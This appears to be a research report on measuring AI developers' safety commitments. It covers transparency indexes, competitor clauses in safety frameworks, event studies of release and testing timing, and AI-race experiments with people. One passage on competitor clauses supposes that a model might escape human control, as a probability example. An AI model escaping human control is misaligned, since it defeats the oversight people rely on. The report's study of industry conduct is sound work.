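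A score with a yearly cut-off can miss the delay. A grader who looked for Google's safety tests at the end of 2025 would have found them and given full marks. Google also submitted its own report on Gemini 2.5 for a transparency ranking in December 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). To capture lateness, the indicator would have to record whether the report came out on the day of release, or how many days later.

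In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking a different promise over the same model. That promise was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies had signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The commitments call for public transparency about how each company carries them out, but they set no deadline for reports on individual models and exempt some sensitive information. The White House text is therefore a better basis for the complaint about timing.

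The Seoul commitments contain one clear deadline. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) allows a partial audit. It covers seven of the 16 signatories and uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. Five of the seven, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, had published frameworks by that date. Z.ai, which signed under its earlier name Zhipu, had not, so it missed the deadline by at least 15 months. Mistral's case is less clear. The institute tells it to publish a "full" framework and gives it an F in that area, so it may have published a partial one.

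Five out of seven is a good result for a promise with no penalty for breaking it, although publishing a framework takes little effort. According to the same index, four of those five companies have since weakened or dropped pledges to pause.

### The two main indexes

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, called for a pause in AI development in 2023. For its index, seven experts grade nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence from public documents and a survey of the companies. Each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averages the grades and keeps each expert's grades confidential.

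Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports which companies answered the survey.

| Company | Score | Grade, July 2026 | Grade, December 2025 | Answered survey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | Yes |
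| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not graded | No |

Four companies' grades fell, Meta's rose, and three stayed the same. Some of these changes are smaller than they look. OpenAI missed keeping its C+, which starts at 2.3, by 0.02 points, a gap that a single reviewer could have closed. xAI's fall from D to F is harder to dismiss because it skipped the grade in between.

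The five companies that answered the survey also got the five highest scores. Companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to answer questions about it, but answering may also raise a company's grade, because reviewers can only give credit for what they know. Z.ai scored 0.01 points higher than Alibaba, which is too small a difference to conclude that Z.ai is safer.

The index measures more than whether companies keep their promises. Reviewers grade companies against their own ideas of responsible conduct. For example, they criticised Anthropic for its military work. Some of them have campaigned for stricter rules, and one called the companies' lack of progress "scandalous". This doesn't make their grades wrong, but a panel of engineers from the industry would probably have chosen different weights. Because the individual grades are confidential, outsiders can't tell how much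 the seven reviewers disagreed.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures only how much developers disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that xAI and the image developer Midjourney each scored 14, among the lowest scores in the index's history.

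The fall from 58 to 40 partly reflects changes in the index, because the 2025 edition introduced new indicators and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. A fair estimate of the trend would compare the same companies on the same questions. This index and the White House scores are also not independent evidence that disclosure is poor, because Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both and the White House study's method came from the index. Klyman joined Google in October 2025, after the team had finalised the scores.

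### What a score can hide

The White House scores measure disclosure, and a company can protect its weights well without describing how. It may have good reason to say little, since details would help a thief. The 17% average could therefore reflect poor security or just limited disclosure.

Disclosure can also make conduct look better than it was. OpenAI got full marks for red-teaming, largely because of the system card for its o1 model. According to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, the Washington Post reported in the same year that OpenAI had rushed the tests of another model, GPT-4o, into one week, and that staff had planned the launch party before they knew the model was safe. Wang and colleagues could not count this because they excluded press reports. Their rule is fair in that it treats all companies alike, but it lets each company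 decide what evidence is used to score it.

One reply to this criticism is that the companies also promised disclosure. A company that promised to publish its safety tests and didn't has broken that promise, whatever it did internally. This holds for the public reporting commitment, which accounts for seven of the 30 indicators. On those seven, Anthropic has a perfect score, while OpenAI's 71% is below the scores of Amazon, Google, IBM and Nvidia. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the companies did not promise to publish evidence for the other seven commitments, so a 0 on any of the remaining 23 indicators doesn't establish a breach, though it is a reason to ask the company what it did.

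Vague promises are easy to keep. All the signatories promised to "advance" safety research and to protect children, but nobody specified how much of either would be enough. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platform stops it from detecting some abuse. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which they would presumably have done anyway to sell the models. But only Anthropic and OpenAI documented red-teaming that covered all the risks on the White House's list.

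Loose wording also lets two careful assessors reach opposite conclusions. OpenAI's bug bounty programme rewards people who report flaws. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told Transformer in 2024 that the programme excluded problems with OpenAI's models. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI both marks for third-party reporting, citing its 2023 announcement of the programme. If Stein-Perlman was right, OpenAI should probably lose both marks, which would put it behind Anthropic.

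The programme also predates OpenAI's commitments by three months. OpenAI launched it in April 2023, and Wang and colleagues searched for actions from the beginning of that year. So a mark shows that a company's conduct matched its promise, but the company might have done the same without the promise. To detect the promise's effect, a researcher would have to count only what changed after the company signed.

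Once a rubric is public, companies can tailor their disclosures to it. Seven of the 13 companies in the Transparency Index prepared their own reports, while the researchers wrote the other six from what they could find. Anthropic has a web page that matches each of its commitments with what it has done, which helps the public and also graders looking for a quotation. Both practices can raise a company's score without changing how it tests its models, though neither is dishonest. A researcher could check for this by drawing new indicators from the same promises, keeping them secret until the cut-off date, and comparing the results with those from the published list.

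### Whether the Frontier Model Forum made a difference

The six highest scorers on the White House commitments were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safe development of frontier AI. Its members averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September.

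These two findings overlap almost entirely, because the seven companies that signed in July were the six that now belong to the Forum, plus Inflection. Inflection never joined the Forum and scored 37%, which suggests that signing early did little by itself. But this is weak evidence, because Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff in March 2024, leaving few people to write safety reports.

Belonging to the Forum also earned members two marks, one for sharing information with other companies and one for joining a body that shares information about risks. Without those two indicators, the members' average drops only from 74% to 73%, and their lead over the other companies shrinks by three or four points. They still lead, at least in what they disclose.

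That still doesn't show that the Forum caused it. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in the same month they made their promises, and the same concerns may have led them to do both. Members also tend to be large, with lawyers and policy staff who can document what the company does. The commitments fit their business better than that of Salesforce or Adobe. But the Forum may have had some effect, since it has published technical reports meant partly to help companies comply.

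Amazon and Meta joined the Forum only in May 2024, so their progress could help test whether membership matters. Most of the documents have dates, so someone could rescore the companies as of April 2024 and compare Amazon's and Meta's progress since then with IBM's and Nvidia's. If membership matters, Amazon and Meta should have improved faster, particularly on the topics of the Forum's technical reports. Two companies are a small sample, though, and either may have joined because it was already planning to do more.

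### Which explanations fit the scores

The reputation explanation predicts that companies take more care over safeguards that outsiders can see. In the White House scores, companies did much better on public reporting (64%) than on protecting weights (17%), but this gap is weak support for the explanation. The graders looked only at public documents, so they would have found less evidence of hidden safeguards even if companies guarded their weights perfectly. Rewards for outsiders who report flaws are a better test because they work only if people know about them. Companies averaged just 34% on these rewards and half scored zero, which counts mildly against reputation as a general explanation.

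Government pressure may explain why the companies signed, but it can't by itself explain why their scores ranged from 13% to 83%, because the White House asked nearly the same of all of them. Something about the individual companies must explain the difference. Stanford HAI similarly concludes from the Transparency Index that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, rather than on industry-wide incentives.

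This would favour convictions and governance if incentives didn't also differ between companies. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* shows that companies selling mainly to other businesses disclose considerably more than the rest, and score about five times as many points on average for disclosing how they build their models. Business customers often ask for documentation before they buy, so what looks like a company's character may be a response to its customers. To separate the two, we would need to compare companies that have the same kind of customers but different leaders, or study a company that changed its customers while keeping its leaders.

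The scores are least informative about the competitive dilemma and the assurance problem, because scores from a single date can't show how a company responds to a rival's move. They are slightly more informative about imitation. Scores vary less among Forum members than among other companies, with standard deviations of 7 and 11 points respectively, but members are also more alike in size and business, which could also explain their similar scores.

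Repeating the White House scoring with a cut-off at the end of 2026 would be a stronger test of whether government pressure explains companies' behaviour. Since the original cut-off, the administration that obtained the promises has left office, and California and the European Union have made some of the same disclosures compulsory. If companies respond mainly to governments, their scores should rise on what the law now requires and stagnate or fall on the other promises, such as bug bounties and research on society's greatest challenges. If a company kept improving on both, its behaviour would need another explanation.

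## Measuring how companies respond to rivals

To measure how a company responds to a rival's move, we need to observe the company before and after the move and estimate what it would have done otherwise.

Several developers state in their safety frameworks what they may do if rivals take less care, so successive versions show how a company plans to respond. Researchers can find out what it actually does by running an event study, which compares its behaviour just after an event with what we would expect without the event.

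### Comparing versions of a safety framework

The comparison should start from the full texts, because a company's own summary can leave out important details. In announcing its new framework in April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer "releases" a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under the framework itself, the other developer only has to "develop or release" such a system, so a rival's unreleased model could be enough.

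For each rule, the analyst should record what triggers it, what the company must then do, who decides, and what excuses the company from complying. Anthropic posts old versions of its framework, several with a marked-up copy showing every change, but there is no such copy for version 3.0, which was a complete rewrite. Rules can also move between documents, so a promise dropped from a voluntary framework may survive in a legal compliance document. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026), and Anthropic has a similar document.

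The table sets out the main changes in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and in version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old rule | Release no model above "medium" risk | Train or release no model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable |
| New rule | Release a model with High capability only once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk; with Critical capability, have safeguards during development too | Keep existing protections whatever rivals do; recommend stronger ones to the whole industry |
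| What rivals can change | OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival's dangerous model lacks comparable ones | Anthropic will delay if it is clearly ahead, or if all its close rivals are careful and it has not matched them |
| Main conditions | Confirm the facts, add no meaningful risk, announce the change, stay more protective than the rival | Only for "highly capable" models, and only with clear or strong evidence about every competitor |
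| Stated reason | A rival's unsafe model limits how much OpenAI's safeguards can reduce the overall risk | If careful developers pause alone, the least careful ones set the pace |

OpenAI's old rule was less strict, compared with the new one, than Fortune's (2025) report suggests. The first framework graded risk both before and after safeguards and applied the limit to the grade after safeguards, so OpenAI could already have released a model with dangerous abilities if its safeguards brought the risk down to medium. The more important change is that outsiders could compare a grade of "medium" with a published scale, but OpenAI has no scale for "sufficiently".

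The new version also added a competitor clause, which lets a company relax its own rule because of what rivals do. The clause drew criticism, but a less noticed line in the same document may matter more. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, judges whether the safeguards for each planned release are good enough, it considers, among other things, the risk that other companies' models already create. The clause's conditions don't apply to this judgement, so a rival's carelessness could make a release easier to approve without OpenAI invoking the clause. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, which might reveal that this had happened.

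Anthropic's policy has mentioned rivals from the start, and *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) traces how the passage broadened. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. From October 2024, the policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed or was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent measures. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

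Before version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic started from a high level of future safeguards and could lower it if rivals did less, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Now it starts from a lower level and goes higher only if rivals do or if it has a clear lead. It also dropped its promise to pause if it couldn't keep the risk acceptable, but kept its existing protections. Semafor described the old promise as a duty to stop training unless Anthropic could be certain that the AI would be safe. The policy was never that strict, so anyone who compares the new text with press accounts like this one will overestimate the change.

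Taken at face value, the new commitments suggest that Anthropic faces an assurance problem, since it promises to hold back if its rivals do. But they cover only models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, leading research teams, and the evidence they require is hard to get. Suppose Anthropic has four competitors with such models, all four are careful, and it has an 80% chance of obtaining strong evidence about each. If these chances are independent, it will have evidence about all four only 41% of the time, so the commitment won't apply in the other 59% of cases even though everyone is being careful.

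In April 2026 Anthropic added that it might pause in other circumstances, and called this mostly a clarification. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July, the company says it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer even in cases its commitments don't cover. No one could show that Anthropic had broken a promise to consider pausing, but the sentence matters for predictions because it means a unilateral pause would be consistent with the policy.

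### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published a safety framework. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, openly or by implication, to how risky competitors' models were.

Google DeepMind's first framework, published in May 2024, did not tie its safety measures to what other developers did. In February 2025 the company added that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September 2025, but still allowed itself to adjust its security if a model was no more capable than public models with weaker security. Google's clause became narrower within eight months, so these provisions do not always expand over time.

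Under Meta's February 2025 framework, a model reaches the "critical" level only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that model. If a rival already offers a model that could do the same damage, Meta's model may fall outside this definition, and Meta needs no exception to its rule. So the order in which companies finish comparable models can determine whether a model needs the strictest safeguards. It's unclear how Meta applies this in practice.

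xAI had also published a framework, but isn't among the six. Williams and colleagues counted "at least" six, so this is only weak evidence that xAI had no such passage.

### Whether anyone has used a competitor clause

OpenAI would have to announce that it was using its clause, and it seems not to have done so. Anthropic apparently replaced its own clause without ever using it. The passages that Williams and colleagues quote from Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon include no promise to announce such a change, so outsiders might not notice if one of those companies relaxed a safeguard because of a rival.

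A company might find OpenAI's clause difficult to use because it would have to establish that the rival's model is as dangerous as claimed, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own would add little risk. Companies struggle to make such judgments even about their own models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections in 2025 before it had determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them.

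Even with perfect information, a second unsafe model can add risk. Someone who wants to build a weapon may not know about the first model, may have trouble switching to it, or may get further by using both. If each of two models has a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost double that of a single model. Williams and colleagues therefore doubt that companies could often show the extra risk is small. They also worry that the least careful developer could set the standard for everyone else. OpenAI's condition that it must remain more protective than the rival wouldn't prevent this, because "more protective" could mean only slightly more.

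OpenAI more recently gave reason to doubt that it could meet its first condition. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI said in late 2026 that it had held back its most capable models without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. If OpenAI can't tell whether its rivals' safeguards are comparable, it can hardly "rigorously confirm" that they are not.

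In the best-documented recent use of the framework, described in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company classed a model as Critical in cybersecurity for the first time and required stronger rather than weaker safeguards before release. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). An analyst can compare the rewritten text with the April 2025 version to see whether the competitor clause remains, and especially whether OpenAI would still have to announce using it.

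### Why a clause doesn't show that competition caused it

Anthropic has been unusually open about competition. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", PC Gamer reported. The company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider, according to Firstpost. These statements are decent evidence that its leaders were thinking about competition, although blaming rivals is also a more flattering explanation for dropping a promise than most others.

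Anthropic (2026) also presented the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked, fix what hadn't and make its decisions more transparent. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because that would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. They also note that Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, thinks some of the higher security standards are currently impossible to meet. A company without rivals would also have had to revise a standard that nobody can meet, although it could instead have paused until it found a way to meet it.

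In the policy itself, Anthropic explains the change by describing a scenario in which one developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, which it says "has not yet arisen". So Anthropic seems to have responded to what it expected from rivals rather than to anything a particular rival had done. Someone searching for an event that caused the change would probably not find one.

Anthropic broadened its clause in October 2024. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in February 2025, and OpenAI followed in April. This order fits imitation well, but the Seoul commitments' deadline, also in February, is a simpler explanation for the four published that month. OpenAI does acknowledge in its framework that two of its new reports parallel Anthropic's and that Meta's framework partly inspired its criteria for choosing which dangers to track.

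Competition alone does not easily explain which companies have such passages. Microsoft and Amazon have them, although neither was among the leading developers in early 2025, while xAI may have none, even though it competes directly with the leaders.

We learn more from which promises a company weakened. If competition is the cause, a company should drop promises that would slow it down or lose it customers when rivals don't follow, and keep the rest. Anthropic's rewrite fits this pattern, because it dropped the promise to pause and added regular risk reports. But legal caution could explain much the same changes, because as laws begin to refer to these documents, lawyers would most like to remove a firm promise to pause. To separate the two explanations, we would look for promises that are legally risky but have little effect on speed or sales, such as a promise to publish every safety incident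 by a fixed deadline. Cautious lawyers would soften those too, whereas a company worried only about speed would keep them unchanged.

### Setting up an event study

Economists developed event studies to measure how share prices respond to news. Eugene Fama and colleagues used one in 1969 to study stock splits. They estimated each share's expected return from how the market moved, and treated the difference between the actual and expected returns as the effect of the news. In a study of how an AI developer responds to a rival, the outcome might be the date of its next release, the number of days it spends testing, or whether its chief executive issues an emergency order, instead of a share's return.

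The researcher has to make three choices, preferably before looking at the outcomes.

1. The event. A rule such as "a rival's model overtakes the company's best model on a named index" prevents the researcher from picking only the launches that someone seemed to respond to.
2. The window. A company can move a finished model's launch by days or weeks, but needs months to train a new one, so two to six weeks is a reasonable window for release dates. A longer window would also include other events.
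3. The baseline. This is what the company would have done without the event. Its published schedule is the best public source, followed by its usual interval between releases.

Anthropic's rewrite shows why the baseline matters. Williams and Freund feared that other companies would respond by weakening their own frameworks. Suppose Google DeepMind had published a new version of its framework within six months of the rewrite. Google's first three versions came out about eight months apart, and at that rate there would be about a 75% chance of a new version in any six-month period. The timing would therefore be very weak evidence that Google was responding to Anthropic, and we would have to check whether the new version dropped the same promises as Anthropic's.

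### How OpenAI responded to DeepSeek and Gemini 3

On 17 January 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI's o3-mini model would arrive in a couple of weeks. Three days later, DeepSeek released R1, a cheap model that nearly matched OpenAI's best public reasoning model. A week after that, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January, on schedule, so R1 had no measurable effect on its date. OpenAI also launched a research tool on 2 February, but that product had no public schedule, so we can't tell whether OpenAI moved the launch.

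Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, and it overtook OpenAI's models on many public tests. The Information and The Wall Street Journal reported that Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff on 1 December. He told them to concentrate on improving ChatGPT, and postponed work on advertising, agents for shopping and health, and a personal assistant called Pulse. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. The Journal also reported that executives had overruled employees who wanted more time to improve the model.

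OpenAI's emergency order is better evidence that it was responding to Gemini 3 than the release of GPT-5.2 is. GPT-5.2 came out within 23 days of Gemini 3, but if OpenAI makes eight releases a year on random days, there is a 40% chance of at least one in the 23 days after any given date. Emergency orders are rarer. Altman said in December that he expected to issue one once or twice a year, so the chance of one in any given 13-day period is only about 5%.

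That 5% applies only if the researcher chose Gemini 3 as the event in advance. If three rivals make eight releases a year each, someone who starts from the order and looks back for a release that might explain it has a 57% chance of finding at least one in the previous 13 days, even if the order had nothing to do with any of them. The order was very probably a response to Google, because Gemini 3 was a fairly obvious choice and the memo was about competition, but the fact that it came soon after a rival's launch is weak evidence by itself.

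OpenAI can't have built GPT-5.2 in response to the order, because nobody trains and tests such a model in ten days. In the same memo, Altman reportedly told staff that a new reasoning model was due the following week. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said that the extra resources had helped but that the order was not the reason the model came out that week. Gemini 3 could at most have moved the release date by days or weeks, and the Journal's report about overruled employees suggests it may have done so. Those employees reportedly wanted to improve the model, which isn't the same as wanting more safety tests. The order clearly did move people from advertising and other new products to the main one.

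Waiting for more events won't help much unless researchers can better estimate when a company would have released without the rival's launch. For that, a single internal planning document may be more useful than years of release dates. Suppose that a rival's launch typically brings the next release forward by ten days. A researcher who knows only that releases come about every 45 days, with a standard deviation of about 45 days, needs around 160 events to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If she has the original schedules, and companies normally miss those by about a week, she needs only a handful.

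### How long OpenAI tests its models

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the tests, reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but some had less than a week with o3, which OpenAI was about to release. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. The Decoder noted that OpenAI's revised framework appeared shortly after these reports.

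Testing time can vary between testers of the same model, however. METR had access to o3 for three weeks, while other testers had days. Comparing GPT-4's longest test with o3's shortest would exaggerate the fall in testing time. GPT-4 was also the first model of its generation, whereas o3 followed a similar model that OpenAI had already tested.

OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. In its framework, OpenAI explains that advances in reasoning let it improve models with less training than before, so it releases them more often and needs tests that keep up. This is a plausible alternative to competitive pressure as an explanation, but it doesn't fully answer the concern. Automated tests can quickly check for dangers that their designers expected, but the GPT-4 tester's account suggests that some dangers take time to find because nobody has thought to look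 for them.

Testing time fell from six months to a few days over two years, and an event study can explain that trend only by comparing models. For each model, the researcher would record how many days testers had with a nearly final version and whether a close rival had recently overtaken the company. If automation explains the fall, testing should get steadily shorter whatever rivals do. If competition explains it, testing should be shortest just after a rival pulls ahead or just before a rival's expected launch.

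GPT-4o, which OpenAI reportedly tested for one week, fits the second pattern. OpenAI presented it on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. This is only one case, and OpenAI could have chosen the date for publicity and still tested for longer by starting earlier. But the conference date was public months in advance, so Google's plans could have affected the length of the test as well as the launch date.

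More recent evidence suggests otherwise. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, OpenAI says that it has introduced new requirements since July, including a safety review before a model advances to each new stage, and that these slow its releases. If testing did become longer while rivals kept releasing models, competition does not always shorten it. To confirm this, an outsider would need to know how many days models were tested before and after July, preferably from the testers themselves.

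### Two launches on the same day

On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, both aimed largely at programmers. Coincidences like this are common when companies release models often, so the shared date doesn't prove that the two companies respond to each other.

Suppose that two companies each make eight releases a year on random days. There are 8 × 8 = 64 ways to pair a release by one with a release by the other. A pair falls within two days of each other if the second release lands on any of five days: the same day, the two before or the two after. The expected number of such pairs per year is therefore:

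64 × 5/365 = 0.88

The chance of at least one such pair in a year is about 58%. For releases on exactly the same day, the expected number of pairs is 64/365, or about 0.18, so the chance of at least one is 16%.

These figures are for two companies that the researcher chose beforehand. Five companies make ten possible pairs, so the expected number of same-day releases rises to about 1.8 a year. Someone who watches the whole industry for a striking coincidence will usually see one soon.

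Coincidences are even more common when companies prefer certain weekdays, and they rarely launch important models at weekends. If two companies release only on Tuesdays, Wednesdays and Thursdays (5 February was a Thursday), the expected number of same-day pairs rises from 0.18 to 0.41 a year.

Other shared causes could also bring launches together:

- Conferences and big public events attract customers' attention at the same time. The Super Bowl took place three days after the two launches, and both companies had bought advertisements.
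- Developers depend on the same few suppliers of chips. When a new generation of chips arrives, several companies may start training larger models in the same month and finish them at around the same time.
- Plans leak. Staff move between companies and have friends at others, journalists receive briefings before a launch, and customers try models early. A company can therefore respond before the event that it is responding to.

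Leaks pose a different problem from shared weekdays, because a company that moves its launch after hearing of a rival's plan is responding to the rival. A study that starts its window on the rival's launch day would miss that response. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on 12 November 2025, six days before Gemini 3. If OpenAI had heard Google's date, that release may have been a response, but a study that began on 18 November would treat it as part of the baseline.

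A simple test can check whether two companies' releases fall close together only because of chance or weekday habits. The researcher lists both companies' releases for several years and counts how many fall within two days of each other. She then shifts one company's whole calendar by a random number of weeks, counts again, and repeats this a few thousand times. Shifting by whole weeks keeps every release on its usual weekday and preserves the company's normal spacing. If the real count is higher than in 95% of the shifted calendars, chance and weekday habits are unlikely to explain it. Shared conferences and chip deliveries could still explain it, so she should repeat the test without the weeks around major events.

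TechCrunch reported that both companies had planned to launch at 10 a.m. Pacific time on 5 February and that Anthropic then moved its launch 15 minutes earlier. The closeness of the launches is weak evidence of a response, because if companies tend to launch within the same two hours of the morning, two launches on the same day have about a 23% chance of being within 15 minutes of each other. The change of plan is better evidence. If the report is right, Anthropic probably did respond to OpenAI, but a change of 15 minutes doesn't reduce testing, and it doesn't show that either company chose the day because of the other.

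### What disk-drive makers add

Economists have studied responses to rivals for longer in industries with better records than AI. In *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (1997), Josh Lerner examined makers of hard disk drives between 1971 and 1988. The companies competed largely on density, or how much data fits on a given area of disk. Lerner found that firms behind the leader innovated more than the leader did.

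The economist Jennifer Reinganum gave a reason for this in 1983. When the leader brings out a better product, many of the buyers would otherwise have bought its old one. A follower with a better product takes customers from the leader, so it has more to gain. But a firm that is very far behind may give up, because even a large improvement wouldn't put it in the lead. Followers close to the leader should therefore try hardest.

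This reasoning seems to apply to AI developers too, since many buyers of a new Claude model already paid for the old one. A follower such as Meta or xAI has fewer such customers. If the same incentive operates, leads among the top developers should be short, and a leader who spends an extra month on tests should expect close followers to use that month to catch up.

Several differences weaken the comparison. AI developers increasingly use their own best models to build the next ones, which helps the leader in a way that a better disk drive didn't. Followers can learn from the leader's published work and even train on its models' answers, so a follower may improve faster without trying harder. Test scores are also a less reliable measure than disk density, which is a physical quantity, because a company can tune a model to do well on a particular test. Finally, Lerner's finding concerns innovation,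 not how careful companies are. A follower can catch up by hiring more researchers or by testing less, and only testing less makes its models more dangerous.

Counting how often a follower takes the top place on a common index can mislead anyone who repeats the study on AI developers. With three equally innovative companies, one of the two followers would set the next record two thirds of the time by chance. If the leader set no more than five of 30 new records, chance would be an unlikely explanation, since it would produce such a result only about 4% of the time. But even this would not establish Lerner's pattern, because the leader has usually just released a model and needs months to prepare another, while its rivals are already partway through theirs. If three companies took turns setting 30 records, the leader would never set the next one, even though no company was trying harder than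 the others. A safer method is to record each company's position at the start of a year and compare how much their best scores rise over the next twelve months.

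## Running race experiments with people and language models

In an event study, researchers have to estimate what a company would have done if its rival hadn't launched a model. An experiment lets them run the same race many times, changing one condition to see what else changes. No real company would agree to this kind of experiment. OpenAI, for example, wouldn't skip safety tests on a randomly chosen half of its models so that researchers could see how Google responds. Researchers therefore set up small artificial races in which paid volunteers or language models play the companies.

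### The race game

Both experiments below adapt a game from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). Two developers move towards a large prize over many rounds. In each round a developer plays Safe, which costs something and moves it one step, or Unsafe, which costs nothing and moves it faster. Unsafe also earns a larger share of the round's revenue, but it raises the chance of a setback that wipes out the developer's earnings. Han and colleagues simulated the game rather than having people play it. Members of the simulated population follow one of three strategies (always Safe, always Unsafe, or start Safe and then copy the rival's last move) and imitate whoever earns more.

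Suppose the prize is large and close, and Unsafe play is 1.5 times as fast as Safe play. If constant Unsafe play brings less than a 33% risk of a setback, Unsafe play spreads and everyone is better off. If the risk is above 78%, Safe play spreads. Between 33% and 78%, the players would all earn more by playing Safe but end up playing Unsafe. This range widens as the number of competitors grows.

Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, found much less Unsafe play when a few players compete with many rivals and most compete with only a few. The original version seems closer to the situation of frontier developers, because they are few and compete directly with each other.

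### What people did when they played it

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play the game for money. The data supported neither of the hypotheses they had registered before collecting any data. People didn't play Unsafe less often when the maximum risk of a setback was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general willingness to take risks didn't predict how they played. The finding in the paper's title comes from later exploratory analyses, so it is better treated as an idea to test in the next experiment than as a confirmed result.

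The participants came from Prolific, a website for paid studies, and played in anonymous pairs. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player's company one step and Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps. Players also earned a small amount of an experimental currency each round.

| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player plays Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
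| Player plays Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

From the fifth round on, every round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever had moved further won 100 units, and tied players split them. The winner, but not the loser, then risked losing everything earned in the race. The chance of that loss was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had played Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything.

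Players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both the 60% and the 90% group. With groups this size, the true difference could still be around six percentage points in either direction, but a large effect is unlikely. This is a problem for the evolutionary approach, because Fernández Domingos and Han's own model predicts that when players strongly imitate success, Unsafe play will be very common at 60% and almost vanish at 90%. The model fits the data best when imitation is very weak and players switch strategies at random more often.

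After seeing how people played, the researchers added the group with a maximum risk of 10%. Its players chose Unsafe 64% of the time, significantly more often than players in the other two groups. But the three groups also played on different dates and had a different mix of people. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group and only 23% of the 60% group. The difference in how often players chose Unsafe is no longer statistically significant in regressions that control for nationality and allow for paired players influencing each other.

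### What the payoffs reward

Suppose first that each player must pick one strategy for the whole race. The table gives a player's expected earnings at each maximum risk.

| Player | Rival | 10% | 60% | 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always Safe | Always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

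At 10% there is no dilemma, because two Unsafe players earn slightly more than two Safe ones. At 60% and 90%, the players face an assurance problem, in which each does best by matching the other.

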